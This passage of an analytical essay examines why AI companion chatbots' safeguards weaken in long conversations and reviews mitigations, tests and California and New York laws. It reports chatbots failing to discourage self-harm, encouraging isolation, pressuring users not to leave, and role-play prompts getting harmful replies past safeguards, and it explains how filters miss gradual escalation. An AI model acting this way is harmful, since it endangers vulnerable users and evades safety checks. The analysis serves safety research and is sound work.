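OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a way to carry warning signs from one chat to the next. OpenAI says a specially trained model writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier messages that might matter in a crisis. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. For example, if a user asks for help with a farewell letter, the model could use a summary that records that the user talked about suicide a few days earlier.

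Safety summaries are separate from the memories that personalise ordinary chats, but they could have similar faults. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score suggests that they contain some errors, though OpenAI gives no examples and doesn't say who or what scored the summaries.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to take more account of earlier messages in the same chat. It then tested how often the model gave the intended safe response when a risk became clear only gradually. OpenAI reported how much this rate improved, but not the rate before or after the update. Because the rate can't exceed 100%, each improvement sets an upper limit on the rate before the update. That limit depends on whether OpenAI meant a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. For example, a 50% improvement on a rate of 40%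 would bring it to 60% in the first case and 90% in the second.

| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate, if the increase is relative | Highest possible earlier rate, if it is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chat, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long chat, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several chats, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
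| Several chats, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

On either reading, the model failed to give the intended response at least a third of the time in long chats about suicide and self-harm before the update. This wouldn't follow if OpenAI meant that failures fell by half, but it described the figures as improvements in safe responses. The rate of intended responses after the update could be anywhere up to 100%. A relative rise from 60% to 90% would eliminate three-quarters of the failures, while one from 20% to 30% would eliminate only an eighth.

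The starting rate of at most 67% is well below the 95% that OpenAI had reported seven months earlier, but the two tests used different conversations and perhaps different models. A request for suicide instructions is dangerous whatever came before it, whereas the May tests used requests that might look innocent without the earlier messages. A model could do well on explicit requests and still miss danger that builds gradually.

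All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company reported no outside replication. In *DelusionEval*, an independent test, GPT-5.4 more often failed to discourage self-harm when it read hundreds of earlier messages. This shows that the underlying weakness persisted in newer models, but not whether the updates worked, because the test used the model without ChatGPT's added safeguards.

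None of OpenAI's published figures measures whether a chatbot becomes more romantic, jealous or controlling as a chat grows. The closest are its figures on emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to ChatGPT that displaces a person's relationships or obligations. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the October version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the August version. OpenAI didn't break this result down by conversation length. The May figures cover only self-harm and harm to others.

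### Has the model practised long conversations?

Safeguards might weaken because models are trained on too few long conversations. Developers teach safe behaviour with examples and feedback, and long conversations take more work to write and grade. If most training examples are short, a model has often been trained to respond to a first mention of suicide, but rarely to the same words after months of jokes and confidences.

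The May results are consistent with this, because OpenAI had updated the training to help ChatGPT recognise warning signs that emerge over a conversation. But extra training can also compensate for a weakness with another cause.

Research on personas also suggests that training on whole conversations can make behaviour more stable. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports that Abdulhai and colleagues reduced inconsistency by more than 55% by rewarding models for staying consistent over many turns. However, a model can play a consistent character and still be unsafe.

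Length alone doesn't always weaken refusals. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, models playing fictional characters refused harmful requests more often as the conversations passed 100 turns, because they slipped out of character and went back to behaving like the ordinary assistant. If unfamiliar length were enough to disable safety training, refusals should have become rarer.

Researchers could test the effect of conversation length by placing the same plea for help after 200 turns about recipes, after 200 turns of intimate conversation, and at the start of a new chat. If the model responded badly after the recipes too, length alone would be enough to cause the problem. If it responded badly only after the intimate conversation, the content would matter more.

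### Do instructions lose their influence?

Another explanation is that the instructions at the top of the context make up a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows, and the model may give them less weight. According to Leins and colleagues, Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suggested that "attention decay" contributed to the drift.

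At each step, the attention weights on all the earlier tokens add up to 1, so new messages compete with the instructions for a fixed total. Suppose the instructions contain 500 tokens, each turn adds 200, and an instruction token gets *w* times as much attention as the average token in the conversation. After *n* turns, the instructions' share is

500w / (500w + 200n)

| Turns so far | Share if all tokens get equal attention (*w* = 1) | Share if instruction tokens get ten times as much (*w* = 10) |
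|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 96% |
| 8 | 24% | 76% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

The instructions' share of the model's attention falls as the conversation gets longer, even if the model strongly favours them. The arithmetic shows only why the idea is plausible, because real models don't use one fixed ratio and a small share of attention can still have a large effect if it falls on the right words.

Later research gives clearer evidence that the drift happens than of why it happens. Leins and colleagues cite Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations got longer. Yan and colleagues (2024) found that models gradually stopped following constraints set by the user and returned to their default behaviour.

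Leins and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who told a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated the student's symptoms after every four messages to check whether the student had drifted from the character description. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, 14 of them from the student. Repeating the full description at intervals, which the researchers did in some conversations, reduced the estimated rate of drift by 35% to 38%.

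Repeating the instructions helped less than it should have if drift came only from their being too far back in the text. The rest of the drift could come from the conversation itself, including self-conditioning. But this isn't a clean test of attention decay, because the model saw each repetition for just one reply and the researchers repeated the instructions at most five times.

Short corrections identifying which symptoms the model was overdoing or underplaying reduced drift by 87%. The corrections contained new information about the model's recent behaviour, so reminding a model of its role may be less useful than telling it what has changed. Leins and colleagues regard the 87% reduction as exploratory because they didn't test the parts of the method separately.

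Fading instructions could explain why an app's added rules lose their effect, which may have happened with GPT-4o in Kirgis and colleagues' tests. They explain the weakening of trained refusals less well, because those refusals depend on the model's parameters and take up no space in the context. OpenAI referred to "safety training", so fading instructions can't fully explain what it described.

In a companion app, the prompt's fading influence could also help the user. If an instruction to avoid encouraging isolation loses influence, a nearby description of the character as clingy and possessive should lose influence too. The model's replies would then depend more on its training and on the conversation.

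### When no single message looks dangerous

Some safeguards may fail in long conversations even if they don't weaken. A filter that checks one message at a time can be as accurate on the two-hundredth message as on the first, but still miss a danger that is only apparent when the messages are read together.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that this is the share of users in danger, and that someone in danger is three times as likely as anyone else to make a certain remark, such as asking who could look after their cat. By Bayes' rule, one such remark raises the probability of danger from 0.15% to 0.45%, which is far too low to justify a crisis response. Six different remarks of this kind, if independent, would raise it to 52%, but a filter that scored each remark separately would put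 it at 0.45% every time.

Real remarks aren't independent. A person writing a sad story might make all six, so the true probability would be lower. Adding up warning signs can cause false alarms for the same reason. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to connect relevant signals without overreacting in ordinary conversations. Its testers had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries.

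The low starting rates implied by the May tests are the best evidence for this explanation, since OpenAI designed those tests around risks that emerge gradually. But it can't explain the hotline example from August, where the user had openly mentioned suicide and ChatGPT had at first responded correctly. The later failure therefore didn't come from an inability to recognise the danger. The 377 flagged messages in the Raine case, if the number is correct, also suggest the danger was visible in single messages.

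One of the newer lawsuits describes both kinds of failure. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor after his son mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter would be unlikely to flag either word. But according to The San Francisco Focal, he also alleges that his son later asked the chatbot directly whether he should kill himself, and that it didn't end the conversation.

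Sexual and coercive escalation can also happen in steps that each look harmless. In ParentsTogether Action's test with the fictional art teacher, Character.AI's filter blocked the attempted sexual scene but not the steps that led up to it. A possessive companion might ask, "Who were you with?", then say, "You didn't write last night," and a week later, "I don't think she's good for you." An ordinary partner could say any of these. To recognise the pattern, a monitor would have to read them together and treat growing control as a risk, which OpenAI's safety summaries currently don't do.

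## Which measures interrupt the loop, and at what cost?

Developers can intervene in four places: the companion's old replies in the context, the version of a reply the user keeps, the notes in memory, and the session itself. Most of the tests below used coding sessions, school maths or ordinary assistants, so they show that a measure can change a model's behaviour, but not how well it would work on a jealous companion.

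### Shortening or removing the companion's replies

Suppose the companion reproaches the user about her friend, and she replies, "Sorry, I should have texted you." The app could change the text in several ways before sending it to the model.

| What the app does | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "A friend? You never mentioned a friend. I spent the whole weekend waiting for you." Then her apology |
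| Summarises the reply | "The companion was upset that the user saw a friend." Then her apology |
| Omits the reply | A placeholder, then her apology |
| Adds a reminder | The reproach and her apology, then a note on how the companion should behave |

In Huang and colleagues' tests with general-purpose assistants, one-sentence summaries usually worked about as well as full replies. The summaries also cut the context to roughly an eighth of its length and made the models' new replies about 25% shorter.

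A summary removes the exact words of the reproach, so they can no longer serve as a few-shot example, but an accurate summary still records that the companion was upset. The user can also lose the companion's pet names, running jokes and way of talking, which are all in its old replies. Shorter answers, though welcome in a chat about code, may disappoint someone who came for company.

If the replies were omitted altogether, her apology would still influence the model, and doing so lowered quality somewhat in the same tests. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to identify which messages require the model's earlier replies. The model needs them to answer "Did you mean what you said on Saturday?" but not "What should I cook tonight?"

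Training can weaken the influence of a model's earlier replies while leaving them in the context. Lin and colleagues used two copies of the same model. One received a whole maths problem in a single message, while the other received it in instalments, with its own premature guesses in between. They trained the second copy to bring its final answer closer to what the first would have written. Accuracy on problems given in instalments rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, and accuracy on whole problems stayed at 90.2%. The model also improved on five other kinds of task not included in the training.

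A relationship has no clean version to train towards, as a maths problem does, so developers would have to decide how the companion should have sounded after that weekend. A model trained to disregard its past replies might also disregard its promise to ask about the soup.

### A short exchange that resets the tone

Ding, Yu and colleagues (*CONTEXTECHO*, 2026) studied drift in 57 real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied the context at various points, asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A model might say it had no preferences after the filler, but choose Python after hours of debugging. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the default assistant.

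That drift was mild but common. After reading the same long session, recorded with Claude, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler.

The researchers then inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens before the question. They used it to remind the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no "relational opinions about the user", and to show it an example of a terse answer. Scores rose almost to the maximum for nearly all the models, and the effect didn't noticeably fade over the length of conversation tested.

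This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that has just read that it has no preferences will naturally deny having a favourite language. The wording of the exchange may not matter much. Repeating the instructions produced equally high scores, and a similar exchange that didn't mention the model's identity worked equally well in tests of whether models kept to a required output format. Ding and colleagues conclude that the exchange acts as a general reset.

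The wording of a reminder matters a great deal to a companion app's user. If her partner suddenly has no opinion of her, she loses the relationship, at least until the character returns. The app could instead insert a reminder that the character is warm and glad when the user sees her friends, but the coding tests don't show whether this would calm a jealous character.

Ding and colleagues also checked whether compaction removes drift. When a long session outgrows the context window, coding tools compact it by replacing much of it with a shorter version. Across 169 compactions, the average score changed by only 0.03 points. However, there was little drift to remove. It averaged just 0.17 points in these sessions according to the main judge, and other judges disagreed even about its direction. Text from unrelated sessions caused similar drift, which suggests that the drift came from working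 on code in general and not from particular replies. In a companion chat, a summary that leaves out a specific jealous scene might reduce drift more.

### When to remind the model, and of what

Leins and colleagues tested the timing and content of reminders in their simulated chats with a student who has ADHD. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed drift by 22% to 27%, somewhat less than repeating the whole character description did.

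Sending reminders when a monitor detected drift worked no better on average than sending them on a fixed schedule. A monitor can react only after the character has changed, whereas a scheduled reminder may arrive earlier. The monitor also interrupted more often, typically triggering four or five reminders per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

The reminders also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the student's symptom score fell by about five points between checks without a reminder, but barely changed after one. Some of that difference comes from an early drop before the reminders began. The effect of the exchange in *CONTEXTECHO* lasted longer, perhaps because the exchange stayed in the context, while each reminder was there for only one reply.

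These reminders were meant to preserve a character, so repeating a description that says "clingy" would preserve the clinginess. Corrections aimed at particular behaviours, the most effective method in the study, seem a better model. An app might tell the companion, out of the user's sight, "You have complained about her friends in three of your last five replies. Ask about her day instead." This doesn't require erasing earlier conversation or breaking character, but someone has to decide that the complaints are a problem, and a user who chose a possessive character may disagree.

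### Limiting drift inside the model

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used in the replayed Llama conversation, leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal activations as it writes. If *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed on it, then

new activations = old activations − v × min(position − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of *v* and raises the position to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ near the average for normal assistant replies and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

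The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character who would go along with harmful requests. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Since these prompts succeeded at least 65% of the time without capping, more than a quarter would still have worked. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same tests, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

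The replayed conversations are closer to companionship. In one, a simulated user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience withdrew from other people, and Qwen wrote, "I will be with you forever". With capping, it still offered emotional support but suggested contact with others. In another, Qwen had encouraged a user who believed they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience, and the capped version responded more cautiously. The cap was active from the start of both replays, so they show that it can prevent a harmful turn but don't test whether it can correct a conversation that has already become harmful.

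None of the four ability tests measured how well the model played a character, which is the ability a companion app would expect the limit to harm. A vampire or a devoted girlfriend is supposed to be far from the default assistant. The developer could set the limit near the character's own starting position, but the axis doesn't distinguish well between tender and threatening characters, so a loving companion could turn cruel without crossing the limit.

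Capping also requires access to the model's internals, so an app that runs an open model could use capping, but one that calls a model through an API can't. Lu and colleagues didn't test any frontier or reasoning models.

### Checking rerolls

An app could filter every version of a reply, but a filter that is good enough for one version may be too weak for ten. Suppose the model writes a forbidden reply 20% of the time at some point in a chat, and the filter misses 5% of those. The user then has a 1% chance of seeing a forbidden reply in one version, but about a 10% chance in ten versions and 26% in thirty. To keep the chance at 1% over ten versions, the filter could miss only about 0.5% of forbidden replies, and a stricter filter would also block more harmless ones.

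Character.AI does filter replies, as the blocked scene with the art teacher showed, though that test didn't establish whether the filter checks every swipe.

Based on the earlier rerolling arithmetic, a cap on the number of versions per turn would probably do little. With a carry-over of 0.8, a user who could compare only two versions instead of three would still reach an intensity of 2.8, down from 4.2. Character.AI limits swipes for free users to save on infrastructure costs, not for safety. A cap could also make conversations worse for people who swipe to get away from a cruel or sexual reply, because if they run out of swipes, that reply stays in the context unless they delete or edit it.

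A third option is to judge the whole sequence of choices. A user with no preference would pick the most intense of three versions a third of the time, so one such choice is weak evidence of a preference. The chance of such a user picking it ten times in a row is about one in 59,000. An app that scored each version could therefore detect a steady preference for jealousy even if every reply passed the filter.

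None of the apps discussed here has said that it does this. The app would have to keep a record of the user's romantic or sexual tastes, which many people would find intrusive. A steady preference also isn't proof of harm, since an adult may be enjoying a melodrama. A gentler use of the record would be to tell the user what has happened and ask about it: "You've often picked the more jealous version. Do you want the story to continue that way?" This would at least help users who had escalated the chat without meaning to.

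### Cleaning up memory

If an app lets users read and delete its memories, they can remove a line such as "gets jealous when the user sees friends". But users have to recognise which entry is causing trouble, and "User feels bad about not texting while she was away" looks harmless. Deleting that entry may also achieve little if the app can still search the original chat and retrieve the reproach that prompted it.

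Marking role-play in the model's notes would help it tell fiction from fact. Instead of "gets jealous", the note might be "In a story on 14 March, the companion played a jealous partner." A label probably wouldn't fully solve the problem. In the MIST experiments, warning the model that its notes might contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy, but much of it remained. Labels are also hard to apply when the user mixes the story with her real life.

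Notes could also expire, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. Expiry works best after the behaviour has stopped. If the user and her companion quarrel about her friends every weekend, each quarrel creates a new note before a 30-day limit removes the old one. The last note disappears a month after the quarrels stop.

Expiry would also delete things the user treasures, unless the app applied it selectively. The app could keep the sister's name and the soup recipe indefinitely but delete inferred feelings after a few days. But the companion might then fail to ask about a grief that has lasted longer.

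### Break reminders

ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long sessions in August 2025. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

Unless the app also adds a pop-up like this to the model's context, only the user sees it, and the next reply is as jealous as it would have been without it. The pop-up helps only if the user stops or if the pause makes her see the conversation differently.

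The announcement gives no figures on whether people take the suggested break. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with farewells suggests that even if a user follows the pop-up's advice and says goodbye, the companion could keep them in the chat with one line hinting that it has something more to say. An app that shows break reminders should therefore also make sure that the companion doesn't try to stop people from leaving.

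Developers can also put a reminder in the context for the model to read. In system prompts published in 2025, Anthropic described a reminder that it adds to the end of the user's message in long conversations to help Claude keep to its instructions. Some users complained that Claude then abruptly became critical or began to question their mental health. These complaints illustrate the drawback of an unexplained correction in the middle of a friendly chat, but they don't show how often this happened or whether the concern was sometimes justified.

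### What the laws require

California and New York both require reminders. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing interaction, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier version of the act had two rules that the final act lacks. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required notices for all users and made operators take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The second rule might have raised questions about rerolls, since a user never knows which swipe will bring the reply she wants.

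New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), covers users of every age. It requires that users be told they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. It doesn't mention taking a break. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the law took effect on 5 November 2025 and carries penalties of up to $15,000 per day.

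Most chats would end long before a three-hour reminder appeared. Half of the Character.AI chats that Chu and colleagues analysed had 32 messages or fewer. At two messages a minute, 32 messages take 16 minutes, and the reminder would appear only after 360 messages. Telling users that they are talking to an AI may also not help, because many users in the delusional chats already knew this and believed that the AI had become conscious.

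New York law defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*). Because the definition joins these criteria with "and", an app without persistent memory might fall outside the law, even if its characters become abusive within one session. The definition also excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so it may not cover some of the general-purpose assistants that people use as companions.

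On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that it replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with a longer list. By default, a child's companion chatbot must have persistent memory switched off (with some exceptions from age 16), limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and send no push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the same protections.

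Switching off memory removes the link between sessions, so *m* falls to zero in the earlier arithmetic. The time limits are less certain to help, because nothing in that summary requires the app to clear the chat. If the child reopens the same conversation the next day, the model reads the same heated messages. Microsoft's limit on Bing, by contrast, made the user start again with an empty context.

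A conversation can also go wrong in well under an hour, as the tests of companion apps showed, so the limit mainly reduces how much of this a child is exposed to. Children who rely on a companion for support also lose something, because it will no longer remember on Thursday what upset them on Monday.

### When the companion suddenly changes

Nearly all these measures work by making the companion less consistent with its past. The reactions to Replika's update suggest that consistency is a large part of what users value. A sudden reset may feel like a rejection to someone who has just confided in the character.

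The least disruptive correction might happen within the story. The companion could say, "I was unfair about your friend. I'm glad you had company on Saturday." People do change their behaviour, so the apology doesn't contradict earlier replies. It also gives the model a new example to continue. A few of Fan and colleagues' participants did something similar when they rewrote an offensive reply as an apology.

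An apology in character wouldn't suit every danger. A companion that has encouraged a user's plan to kill herself needs to respond to the emergency, even if that means breaking character. If the companion has claimed to be a conscious being in hiding, such an apology doesn't correct the false belief.

Hiding a measure from the user also has a drawback. If the app secretly instructs the companion to be less possessive, the user may think the companion has lost interest in her. Explaining the change would spoil some of the illusion, but it would spare her from wondering what she did to cause it.

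### Starting the test after things have gone wrong

Mehta and colleagues recommend testing recovery, which matters because a chatbot that rarely goes wrong may still be slow to recover. Two invented models can illustrate this in a simplified chat where every reply is either calm or jealous, and the chance of a jealous reply depends only on the previous reply.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
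| Chance of a jealous reply after a calm one | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of a calm reply after a jealous one | 2% | 50% |
| Chance that the 5th reply is jealous, after a calm start | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that the 20th reply is jealous, after a calm start | 15% | 9% |
| Chance that the 100th reply is jealous, after a calm start | 32% | 9% |
| Chance of jealousy ten replies after a jealous one | 82% | 9% |

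If *p* is the chance of becoming jealous and *r* the chance of recovering, the long-run share of jealous replies is

p / (p + r)

which is 33% for Model A and 9% for Model B. A five-turn test would favour Model A. Once Model A turns jealous, though, it stays that way for 50 replies on average, compared with two for Model B. A test that starts with a jealous reply reveals this immediately.

*CONTEXTECHO* copied contexts that had already drifted and tested the copies with and without the short exchange. Researchers could use the same method for companions by copying a chat just after the reproach about the friend and giving one copy a summary, another an in-story apology and a third no help. All three would then get the same next ten messages from the user. Generating each continuation a hundred times would show how quickly the jealousy fades and whether it returns.

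Unlike *DelusionEval*, the test would have to keep the model's new replies in the context, so that the model could build on a better answer. The user's messages should also vary between sets of tests, because a model might recover when the user talks about recipes but relapse when she apologises or asks whether it still loves her.

The same test could show some of a measure's drawbacks. After the ten messages, companion users could read the continuations and judge whether the character still seemed the same. If a measure removes the jealousy from one reply but makes the companion unrecognisable, users may simply reroll until the old character comes back.
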